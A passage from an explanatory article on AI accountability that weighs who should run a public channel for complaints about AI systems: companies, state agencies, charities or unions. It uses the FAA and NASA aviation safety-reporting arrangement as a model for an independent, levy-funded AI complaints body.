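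Independent investigation is the strongest safeguard, because the number of complaints does not affect the result of a test on the software. A campaign of false reports can still waste the investigators' time. Checking 10,000 of them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. Grouping similar reports would reduce the work, provided the charity does not discard a whole group because some of its reports are false.

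### Who should run the channel

A company that runs its own channel decides what the public learns. OpenAI chose to publish the 0.1 per cent figure and not, for example, the share of paying customers who used GPT-4o. The posts Wu analysed were most often about OpenAI's response to the dispute and whether users could trust the company, rather than the model's abilities or its companionship. A company can give up some of this control, as Meta did with its Oversight Board.

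A state agency can have legal power to demand records and may last longer than a charity that depends on grants. But governments also use AI to make decisions about their citizens, and a benefit claimant may hesitate to report one public body to another. Officials may favour an industry that the government wants to attract, or target one it dislikes.

A charity or university may win trust more easily, at least among people who share its aims. A union that collects reports about software its members want removed has an interest in the result, as the supplier does. Outsiders also have the least access, so they have the most trouble telling a real pattern in the reports from an organised campaign.

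In American aviation, one agency regulates flying and another collects safety reports. In 1975 the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), invited pilots to report safety problems, but many feared that it would punish them for what they admitted. The space agency NASA took over the collection of reports the following year. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes.

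A similar body for AI could receive complaints independently and get its money from a compulsory levy on suppliers. Unlike a pilot, a rejected applicant rarely knows what went wrong, so the body would also need the same access to records and models as an AI ombudsperson.
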